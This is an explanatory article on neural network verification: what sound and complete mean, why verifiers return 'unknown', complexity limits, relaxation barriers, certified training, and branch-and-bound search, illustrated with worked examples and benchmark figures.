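# Sound but Incomplete Verifiers and the Meaning of "Unknown" Verdicts

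## The three verdicts of a verifier, and what sound and complete mean

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on every input in some range. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Testing runs a network on a finite list of inputs, whereas a verifier takes a whole region of inputs, usually an infinite one, and tries to show that no input in it leads to an unacceptable output. Interest in verification grew because engineers wanted to put trained networks into cars and aircraft, and researchers had found that a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can change how a network classifies it.

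In an early application, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) examined 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives the positions, courses and speeds of two aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre. They proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. No number of simulated flights could have proved this, because distances and angles vary continuously.

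A verifier's run can end with a proof that the property holds, an input that breaks it, or neither, in which case the verifier returns "unknown".

### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to every entry. Verification research has studied the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), more than any other activation. It keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Layer i computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), though the last layer usually omits the ReLU. A unit is active when the input to its ReLU is positive and inactive when that input is negative.

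Katz and colleagues use a tiny network as their running example. It has one input x and two hidden units, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its output is the first value minus the second, which always equals x. The two kinked functions combine into a straight line, which is easy to miss when looking at the units one at a time.

A specification states what the network must do. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) write it in *SoundnessBench* as h(x) > 0 for every x in C. Here C is the set of allowed inputs, and h turns the network's outputs into one number that is positive when they are acceptable.

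The standard example is local robustness. Take an image x₀ with correct label y and a small radius ε, and let C contain every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel. Let h(x) be the score of class y minus the highest score of any other class. If the network gives "cat" 4.1, "dog" 3.6 and "fox" 1.0, and the image shows a cat, then h is 0.5. The network is robust at x₀ if h stays positive throughout C. (Some researchers require only h(x) ≥ 0, which counts an exact tie as safe, so two correct tools can disagree about a network that produces one.)

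Even a small radius covers many images. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, used ε = 0.012 for much of his benchmark study. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, that is about three grey levels out of 255 in either direction. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so up to 7⁷⁸⁴ distinct digital images, roughly 10⁶⁶², lie within the radius. A proof covers all of them but applies only to that one image's neighbourhood. König therefore posed 100 robustness questions for each network. Each question, together with the network and a time limit, makes up an instance.

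### What each verdict claims

"Proved" means that the property holds for every input in C. "Violated" means that the tool has found a counterexample, an input in C for which h(x) is zero or less. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that the run did not determine whether the property is true or false. Combining the three verdicts with the two possible truth values of the property gives six cases.

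| | Verdict: proved | Verdict: violated | Verdict: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Property is true** | Correct | False alarm | Missed proof |
| **Property is false** | Wrong proof | Correct | Missed counterexample |

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives definitions that fit this table. A verifier is sound if every property it returns as true is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. Soundness rules out one cell, the wrong proof, while completeness rules out both the missed proof and the false alarm, because a complete verifier must answer "proved" whenever the property holds.

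Neither definition covers missed counterexamples. Most writers still expect a complete tool to find them, and König says that a sound and complete algorithm, run to the end with sufficient resources, will also correctly determine when a property fails. A sound but incomplete verifier guarantees only that it never gives a wrong proof. A falsifier only searches for counterexamples and never answers "proved", so it cannot give a wrong proof. If it checks each counterexample on the network before reporting it, it also raises no false alarms. Any run of a falsifier can still end with "unknown".

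Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that ignores its input and always prints "unknown" is sound, because it never calls a false property proved, but it is useless. Completeness alone is just as easy, since a program that always prints "proved" is complete. Szász and colleagues give a less trivial example, a method that runs an attack to search for counterexamples and answers "true" if it finds none. This method is complete because a true property has no counterexamples, but it is unsound because the attack can miss counterexamples that exist. To judge how useful a sound tool is, one also needs to know how many true properties it proves.

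The word "complete" needs a similar caution, because it describes an algorithm with unlimited time and memory. König ran five complete verifiers on ordinary processors, using 2,500 robustness instances for ReLU networks trained on MNIST. Of these, 1,913 were decided by at least one verifier and only 42 by all five. Of 2,500 instances from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 972 were decided by at least one verifier and none by all five. The verifiers ran with default settings, and tuning might have helped. Three verifiers that run on graphics processors did much better, together deciding 2,308 of the MNIST instances and 2,364 of the CIFAR-10 instances. Still, someone using one of the slower tools would have seen many instances end undecided, even though the tool was complete in theory.

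### Why no verifier can handle every program

No verifier for programs in general can be both sound and complete, even with unlimited time, because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program P and input w, whether P eventually stops when run on w.

Suppose a sound and complete verifier existed for arbitrary programs. For any program P and input w, we could write a program Q that runs P on w and prints "bad" once P has stopped. The property "Q never prints bad" is true exactly when P runs forever. We would then run the verifier on Q while also running P on w. If P stops, we will see it stop. If P never stops, the property is true, so by completeness the verifier eventually answers "proved", and by soundness it gives that answer only then. One of these two events must happen after a finite time, and either one tells us whether P halts. That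 contradicts Turing's theorem, so the verifier cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in the 1950s. His theorem covers every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. An analyser that accepts arbitrary programs must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer, give no answer, or run forever.

Feed-forward networks avoid undecidability because they contain no loops. A network with 300 units performs a fixed number of operations and stops. This no longer holds if the network's output is fed back in as its next input without limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows this by building ReLU networks only four units wide that, applied repeatedly, imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The digits of a base-4 number represent the machine's tape.

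Whether such a system ever enters a given region is undecidable if the number of steps is unbounded. This matters for controllers, where a network steers a vehicle and then receives the resulting situation as its next input. But the proof relies on exact arithmetic with numbers of unlimited length, which no real controller has. With a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable, though answering it may take a great deal of computation.

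### Why ReLU networks are decidable but hard

A sound and complete method is easy to describe for a single pass through a ReLU network. It checks every pattern of active and inactive units. Fixing a pattern turns each ReLU into either the identity or zero, so the whole network is a linear function on the part of the input region where that pattern occurs. Searching that part for a counterexample is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. If no pattern yields a counterexample, the property is true.

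The method can be applied to the small network with output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where x ranges from −1 to 1, to check whether the output can exceed 1. If the first unit is active and the second inactive, x is at least 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first is inactive and the second active, x is at most 0 and the output is again x. If both units are active or both inactive, x must be 0, and so is the output. None of the four patterns allows an output above 1, so the property is proved.

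With n units there are up to 2ⁿ patterns. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLU units each, so each has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues use the exhaustive method only in the proof that their procedure is complete. Their implementation splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and they found that it could ignore many units.

They also proved that the question "does a counterexample exist?" is NP-complete, so nobody should expect a method that is fast in every case. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Complete" has a different sense here than it does for verifiers, and means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

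The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c", where any of the three may be negated. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 for false and 1 for true. For each clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds up these values. With n clauses, the sum is n exactly when every clause is true, so an input that produces n solves the puzzle.

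*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. The proof included a condition meant to keep every input close to 0 or 1, but the condition as stated also allows an input of 0.5. The proof also used a counterexample, which is a list of real numbers, as its short evidence without showing that those numbers could be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive units as the evidence, since a linear program can recover the input from it.

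The result stands and has been strengthened. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

"Violated" is the easier of the two definite verdicts to back up, because a counterexample is short evidence for it. Nobody knows of evidence for "proved" that is always comparably short, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

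Researchers expect complete verification to take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that it must. The claim is often stated as fact, for instance in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), which says that a complete verifier must use a search that is exponential in the worst case. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time method exists. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but he also points out that the answer might matter less in practice than people assume. A polynomial-time method could exist and be too slow ever to use, or P and NP could differ while solvers work well on the problems people care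 about.

A sharper estimate of the running time needs a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and it is linear on each region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under the hypothesis, going through these regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Because d is in the exponent, the worst case is far milder for an aircraft network with five inputs than for a handwritten-digit network with 784 input pixels.

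Incomplete verifiers avoid the search by replacing the network with a relaxation, a simpler description that includes all the network's real behaviours and some it cannot produce. This makes them faster, but they may fail to prove some true properties.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Older networks, and some current ones, use smooth activations such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. These have no active and inactive halves, so listing patterns does not work. It is an open question whether any method can give exact answers for these networks in all cases.

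In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) connect this to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed around 1950. Tarski had found a procedure that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether one still exists when the exponential function is also allowed. A sigmoid unit can be written in these terms, because y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ. A "yes" to Tarski's question would therefore give a decision procedure for sigmoid and tanh networks.

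Isac and colleagues also prove the converse, but for networks that may use an additional, much less common activation, ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For sigmoid and tanh alone, only the direction from Tarski's problem to networks has been proved. Verifying these networks has not been proved undecidable. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues still described decidability for smooth activations as depending on contested hypotheses.

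Allowing a margin of error makes the problem tractable in principle. In the version that Bournez and colleagues study, the answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. This problem is NP-complete, as verification is for ReLU networks.

Existing tools can still decide many individual instances. In König's study, the verifier VeriNet decided 556 of 600 instances for tanh networks on MNIST, but none of 600 on CIFAR-10. Because these tools are not guaranteed to decide every instance eventually, a verifier that is complete for ReLU networks should not be called complete for smooth ones.

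### Sat, unsat and other names for the same things

In the results of a verification competition, "sat" means that the property is violated and "unsat" means that it is proved, the opposite of what most newcomers guess. VNN-LIB, the file format of the annual competition VNN-COMP, borrows these terms from logic solvers, which look for a solution to a set of constraints. The constraints in a VNN-LIB file describe a failure, which is an allowed input that produces a wrong output. "Sat", short for satisfiable, therefore means that such an input exists, and "unsat" means that none does.

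Confusing sat with unsat reverses the conclusion. In König's study, the slower tools decided 1,913 MNIST instances, of which 1,744 were unsat, so the networks were robust in about nine cases out of ten. The tools also decided 972 CIFAR-10 instances, and 946 of these were sat, so the networks were not robust in nearly all of them.

The meanings of "sound" and "complete" vary too. Isac and colleagues call an algorithm sound if all its answers are correct, "sat" as well as "unsat", and complete if it always terminates. A tool that never gives a wrong proof but sometimes raises a false alarm is unsound by this definition but sound by that of Szász and colleagues. A proof of soundness also usually concerns an algorithm and a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the program people run may contain bugs and the deployed network rounds its numbers. Zhou and colleagues built their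 benchmark to catch wrong proofs caused by such bugs.

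## How approximate bounds leave true properties unproved

To prove that h(x) > 0 for every x in C, an incomplete verifier usually computes a lower bound, a number that h cannot fall below anywhere in C. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is zero or negative, the verifier cannot tell whether the property holds, because the true minimum of h may be far enough above the bound to be positive.

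A network with one input and three hidden units is large enough to show how this happens:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), for x between −2 and 2.

The function f is zero up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 1 and stays there. Its maximum is 1, so "f is below 1.5" is true and "f is below 0.9" is false. A verifier that relies on bounds has to determine this without the graph.

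### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network. Suppose the values v entering a layer lie between l and u, entry by entry. Then Wv + b lies between

W(l + u)/2 + b − |W|(u − l)/2 and W(l + u)/2 + b + |W|(u − l)/2,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The shared part is the layer's value at the midpoint of the ranges, and the last term is the furthest the inputs can push it from there. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the range from l to u into the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

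In the example, x + 1 runs from −1 to 3, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 3. The second unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the third's between 0 and 1. The largest total these ranges allow is 3 − 2·0 + 1 = 4.

Each of the three ranges is exact, but combining them introduces an error. ReLU(x + 1) equals 3 only at x = 2, while ReLU(x) equals 0 only when x ≤ 0. The interval calculation does not track that all three units receive the same x, so it allows a combination of values that no input produces.

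### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps each unit's output tied to its input. Let z be the input to a ReLU, y its output, and l and u the limits on z. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always active and y = z. If u ≤ 0 it is always inactive and y = 0. Only an unstable unit, one with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation. Three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together the three enclose a triangle that contains the bent graph and many points the unit can never produce.

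All three units of f are unstable on [−2, 2]:

| Unit | Range of its input | Interval for its output | Upper side of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) | −1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | ¾(x + 2) |
| ReLU(x) | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ½(x + 2) |
| ReLU(x − 1) | −3 to 1 | 0 to 1 | ¼(x + 2) |

An upper bound on f uses the upper sides for the two units with positive weights, which add up to x + 2. The middle unit has weight −2, so the bound uses its lower sides, which give −2·ReLU(x) ≤ −2·max(0, x). Together, these give f(x) ≤ x + 2 − 2·max(0, x). The right-hand side rises to 2 at x = 0 and then falls, so the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 2, which is half the interval bound but still twice the true maximum.

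### Linear bounds and zonotopes

With triangles, a verifier has to solve a linear program, and in a deep network it needs two more for every hidden unit to find that unit's l and u. Linear bound propagation takes less computation because it keeps only one lower line, y ≥ λz with λ between 0 and 1, along with the upper line. The verifier works backwards from the output, substituting the upper line for each unit with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each unit with a negative one. This leaves a single linear function of the network's input, whose extreme value over a box is easy to compute. CROWN and DeepPoly, which two research groups published separately, both work this way, and Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe them as mathematically identical.

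The quality of the bound depends heavily on λ. For f, the substitution gives f(x) ≤ (1 − 2λ)x + 2. With λ = 0 this reaches 4 at x = 2, and with λ = 1 it reaches 4 at x = −2, so both choices give the same bound as intervals. With λ = ½ the x cancels and the bound is 2, the same as the triangle gives. CROWN and DeepPoly normally set λ to 0 or 1 based on l and u. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the λ that gives the best bound.

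Zonotopes give the same bound by a different method. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables that each range from −1 to 1. Units that depend on the same input share a noise variable, so their errors can cancel. In the usual zonotope, the lower line for an unstable ReLU has the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). That slope is ½ for the middle unit of f, and the resulting bound is again 2.

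These methods are in common use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists the winner, α,β-CROWN, as a linear bound propagation tool, while PyRAT and CORA, which placed third and fourth, use zonotopes. All three combine their bounds with some form of splitting.

### An unknown verdict on a true property and on a false one

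With an upper bound of 2, a verifier can prove neither "f is below 1.5" nor "f is below 0.9". It returns "unknown" for both, although the network satisfies the first property and violates the second. The gap between the bound and the threshold doesn't indicate whether a property is true either. The gap is 0.99 for "f is below 1.01", which is true, and 1.01 for "f is below 0.99", which is false.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 allows the true property to be proved. On the left half, from −2 to 0, the second and third units are always inactive. The first is still unstable, with input between −1 and 1, and its upper line is ½(x + 2), so f is at most 1. On the right half, the first two units are always active and contribute x + 1 − 2x. The third has upper line ½x, which gives f(x) ≤ 1 − ½x, so f is at most 1 here too. Both bounds are below 1.5, which proves the property.

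The same cut helps interval bounds less. The interval bound is 1 on the left half but still 4 on the right. Cutting the right half into five pieces of width 0.4 lowers it to 1.4, which is just enough. A verifier can often prove the same property with a looser bound if it splits more.

No amount of splitting will prove "f is below 0.9", because f(0) is 1. Refuting it requires running the network on a counterexample, and the input where the relaxation peaks is a reasonable one to try. Here the relaxation reaches its peak of 2 at x = 0, where it gives the three units the values 1.5, 0 and 0.5. The real values there are 1, 0 and 0, so the output is 1, which refutes "f is below 0.9" but not "f is below 1.5". In a larger network, the relaxation may peak at an input that satisfies the property even though a counterexample exists elsewhere.

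### The barrier for one unit at a time

Choosing better lines cannot bring the bound on f below 2. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so any convex relaxation that treats each input–output pair separately must include all of it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) places intervals, zonotopes, linear bounds and several methods based on dual optimisation in one framework, and proves that none of them can give a tighter bound than the linear program with a triangle at every unstable unit.

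That would matter little if the limit were close to the truth, so they measured it. They solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the hidden units. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they also ran an attack, a fast bound of the kind used in practice, and an exact solver limited to an hour per run. The table gives their results for one MNIST architecture with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in three ways. Every figure is a percentage of test images, and misclassified images count as not robust.

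| Training | Radius | Misclassified | Shown not robust | Unproved by exact solver | Unproved by best triangle bound | Unproved by fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.43 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On bounds | 0.1 | 4.09 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best triangle bound left 61.59% of images unproved, about ten percentage points fewer than the fast bound. The exact solver proved robustness for at least 27 of those 61.59 percentage points. So the property was true for at least four in ten of the images the triangle bound left unproved. The real share may be higher, because the solver ran out of time on another 18% of all images.

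Salman and colleagues also estimated, for ten images per dataset, the largest radius within which each network is robust. For MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the relaxations could certify. Some of that gap may be due to the attack, which can miss nearby counterexamples.

### Which functions allow exact bounds

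The looseness of the bounds depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The network ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) computes the same hat function as f. Intervals put both inner units between 0 and 2, the input to the outer ReLU between −3 and 1, and the output between 0 and 1. This is the exact range, so even the crudest method proves "f is below 1.5" without splitting.

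Not every function has a network on which interval bounds are exact. The rewritten hat still fails on the range from −0.5 to 0.5, where its true minimum is 0.5 but the interval bound is 0. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Their example has three data points on a line: −2 and 2 with a negative label, and 0 with a positive one. A perfectly robust classifier changes sign halfway between them, at −1 and 1, as the function 2f(x/2) − 1 does. Any such network outputs zero at two different inputs, and they show that interval analysis must then include zero in the output range for some interval strictly between −1 and 1. The network is robust on that interval, but interval analysis cannot prove it, whatever the network's shape.

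The theorem requires robustness at every radius up to half the distance between the points. Interval bounds are more promising at smaller radii, because earlier work had shown that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are accurate to within that tolerance. But Mirman and colleagues proved that interval bounds on a network with only one hidden layer cannot prove robustness at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points that lie two units apart and alternate in label. For α = ½, that means nine or more points.

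Baader and colleagues asked the same question about the tighter relaxations, for continuous piecewise linear functions. They count a network as precisely analysable only if the bounds are exact on every input box. With a single input, intervals can precisely analyse every function that only rises or only falls, and linear bounds and triangles can also precisely analyse every convex function. Baader and colleagues left open whether triangles can precisely analyse all piecewise linear functions of one input.

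With two inputs, triangle bounds can be inexact even for max(x, y). The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y runs from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper side is ½(x − y + 1). Adding y gives an upper bound of 3/2 at x = y = 1, where the true maximum is 1. Rewriting the network does not help here, because Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds. Yet the exact range on a box is easy to find by hand. Since max never decreases as x or y increases, its minimum is at the box's lower-left corner and its maximum is at the upper-right.

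### Relaxing several units together

The barrier applies to methods that treat each ReLU separately and use only its summed input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by considering the individual inputs to that sum, while still treating one ReLU at a time. This is enough for max(x, y), which equals y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, so adding y gives a bound of 1.

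Multi-neuron relaxations enclose the outputs of several ReLUs in one convex set. For f, the tightest such set contains every combination of x and the three unit values that really occurs, plus mixtures of these combinations. The output is a linear function of those values, so its maximum over the set is reached at a combination that really occurs, and the bound is exactly 1 without splitting. Baader and colleagues proved that this approach can handle every piecewise linear function of one input.

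The problem returns in deeper networks. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a small network whose first layer and its ReLUs turn a square of inputs into pairs (u₁, u₂). These pairs include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the expression is 0, so even the best possible convex relaxation of each layer gives a lower bound of 0 or less. Scaling the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

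They then extend the result to relaxations that cover many layers together, up to any fixed fraction of the network short of the whole. Padding the network with layers that change nothing is enough to separate the two parts that the relaxation would need to cover together. They call this the universal convex barrier. They formalised all the proofs in Lean, a proof checker. A convex relaxation of the entire network would be exact, but computing it is as hard as the original verification problem.

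Two remedies restore exactness in theory. One rewrites the network, but constructing the new network requires the bounds that the verifier is meant to compute. The other splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one. Mao and colleagues show that the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-unit relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. However, each bound takes much longer to compute, so using fewer pieces may not save time.

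Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint bounds for only a few units. They choose these units with the rules that other verifiers use to decide where to split. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks than its standard version did, in 17% less time.

The shape of the input region can also cause looseness. If a specification limits the total (Euclidean) distance from an image, C is a ball, and the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre at its corners. For an MNIST image, that is a factor of 28. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, distinguish this geometric loss, which comes from enlarging the set, from functional loss, which comes from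 a poor choice of lines over that set. Their method tracks how each layer stretches and rotates the ball and adjusts the lines to fit. On five image networks, it raised the share of images with a proof by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

### Training networks that are easy to prove

Since the bounds depend on the weights, the network can be trained to make them tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes two basic approaches, adversarial training and certified training. Both aim to reduce the worst loss within a radius of each training image, which takes too much computation to find exactly. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by an attack, so it underestimates the worst case. Certified training uses a relaxation, which overestimates it. Reducing the overestimate both improves the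 network's behaviour and tightens its bounds, and once the estimate is low enough, the relaxation has proved that the image is safe.

The last row of the table above shows the effect. For the network trained on bounds, Salman and colleagues' exact solver finished on every image, and the triangle relaxation came within three percentage points of the exact result. An unknown verdict for this network is also more likely to mean that the image is not robust. More than four in five of the images that the relaxation failed to prove robust were truly not robust, compared with at most 56% for the network of the same size and radius trained on attacked images.

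Training on bounds lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the same experiments, the networks trained this way misclassified 4.09% of test images at radius 0.1, 15.72% at 0.2 and 39.22% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy in 2021 at about 60%, while ordinary networks classified over 95% of unaltered images correctly. They offer their impossibility theorem as an explanation, but it can only be a partial one, because image benchmarks use radii far smaller than half the distance between images with different labels.

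Networks train best with intervals, even though intervals are the loosest relaxation. According to work that Melis and colleagues cite, tighter relaxations give a training loss that jumps and is harder to minimise. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes that most certified training still relies on intervals. Baader and colleagues suspect that tighter relaxations would produce better networks if someone solved this optimisation problem, because these would leave more networks to choose from.

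Recent training methods constrain the network less than pure interval training does by combining interval bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises α times the interval loss plus 1 − α times the loss under attack. SABR propagates a smaller box around an attacked image. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the final proofs, because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

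Progress in certified training has been slower than published results suggest. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that researchers usually report one setting per method, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. They tuned each method across the full range of this trade-off and found that many earlier results came from poorly tuned settings. With equal tuning, the gains of recent years shrank, especially at larger perturbation radii. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

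## Search, time limits and other causes of unknown

Splitting a task and bounding each part can prove properties that a single bound leaves undecided. Most current verifiers automate this and keep splitting until they have decided every part or run out of time. An "unknown" from such a tool depends on both how far the search got and how loose the bounds were. It can also come from running out of memory or from a layer the tool cannot read.

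### The stages of a run

Most runs begin with a falsifier, because finding a counterexample ends the task at once. The usual method is projected gradient descent. It starts from an input in C, takes small steps in the direction that lowers h fastest, and moves the input back into C whenever a step takes it outside. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, uses a simpler falsifier that runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

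If the falsifier finds nothing, the verifier quickly computes bounds for the whole region, which are enough to settle many tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools, and ninth-placed SuperSimple stops after this stage. It runs projected gradient descent, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if the bounds do not suffice. It still finished ahead of several tools that do search, partly because those tools did not attempt every benchmark, as SuperSimple did.

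The third stage is branch and bound. The verifier splits the undecided task in two, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved, and splits the rest again. It can split the range of an input or split on a ReLU unit, treating the active and inactive cases separately.

Suppose a verifier uses interval bounds to try to prove that the network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), whose maximum is 1, stays below 1.01 for x from −2 to 2. It halves every piece of the range that it can't decide. The first cut settles the left half, where the upper bound is 1. On the right, a short piece from 0 to w has an upper bound of 1 + w, so the verifier must keep halving near zero until w is below 0.01. It finishes with 11 pieces after 21 bound calculations. Cutting the right half into equal pieces would have taken 201 pieces. Proving that f is below 1.5 takes only 6 pieces with repeated halving,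 because the margin is wider.

The same procedure never proves that f is at most 1, although this is true, because 1 + w stays above 1 however small w becomes. Splitting on the middle ReLU unit proves it immediately, because this cuts the range exactly at x = 0, and triangle bounds then give an upper bound of 1 on both sides.

Which kind of split works better depends largely on the number of inputs. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for an aircraft network with five inputs, but more than 10⁹²⁴ for a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, splits ReLU units and uses a technique from logic solvers. When it rules out a counterexample for a combination of active and inactive units, it records that combination and skips every later part of the search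 that includes it.

Some tools can also pass the task to an exact solver. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses mixed integer programming, which gives each unstable unit an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. With z, y, l and u as the unit's input, output and input limits, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, the active case, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, the inactive case. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation again. The solver starts from that relaxation and searches over the values of a, so it also uses branch and bound.

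### Complete in principle, incomplete in use

Splitting on ReLU units is complete because, in the worst case, it checks every pattern of active and inactive units. NeVer2's developers note in their entry in Brix and colleagues that their complete algorithm becomes incomplete once someone sets a time limit or a maximum search depth. In practice, everyone who runs a verifier sets one or the other.

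The time limit matters because the work can double at every level. If the verifier can't prove any part at one level, the next level has twice as many parts, and bounding them takes about as long as all the earlier levels together. Thirty levels produce about a billion parts. In this worst case, doubling the time limit adds one more level, and extending it from 116 seconds to a full day adds between nine and ten.

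Good bounds avoid much of this growth by settling parts early. A search that reaches its time limit returns "unknown" whether it was one split away from a proof or would have needed centuries more.

### Six causes of an unknown verdict

| Cause | What happened | Would more time help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose bounds | The tool computed bounds without splitting, and they were too weak | No, it would compute the same bounds again | Splitting, or a tighter relaxation |
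| Time limit | The search stopped with parts still undecided | Yes for ReLU networks, but perhaps more than anyone can afford | Faster hardware, better bounds |
| Memory | The stored parts or sets outgrew the machine | No | More memory, though a timeout may follow |
| Unsupported input | The tool could not read a layer, specification or file | No | Converting the file, or another tool |
| Solver failure | The tool or a solver it calls crashed or returned an error | Rarely | A repair, or another solver |
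| Tiny margin | h comes so close to zero that rounding could change its sign | No | Higher precision, or exact arithmetic |

The competition gives the same score to a timeout, an error and an "unknown", so its totals do not separate these causes. König counted them for the five verifiers that run on ordinary processors. Each run had one processor core, an hour and 3 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the number of undecided instances out of 2,500 for each dataset.

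| Verifier | MNIST: time | MNIST: memory | MNIST: other errors | CIFAR-10: time | CIFAR-10: memory | CIFAR-10: other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1,757 | 200 | 185 | 521 | 200 | 1,472 |
| Marabou | 906 | 593 | 0 | 300 | 400 | 1,400 |
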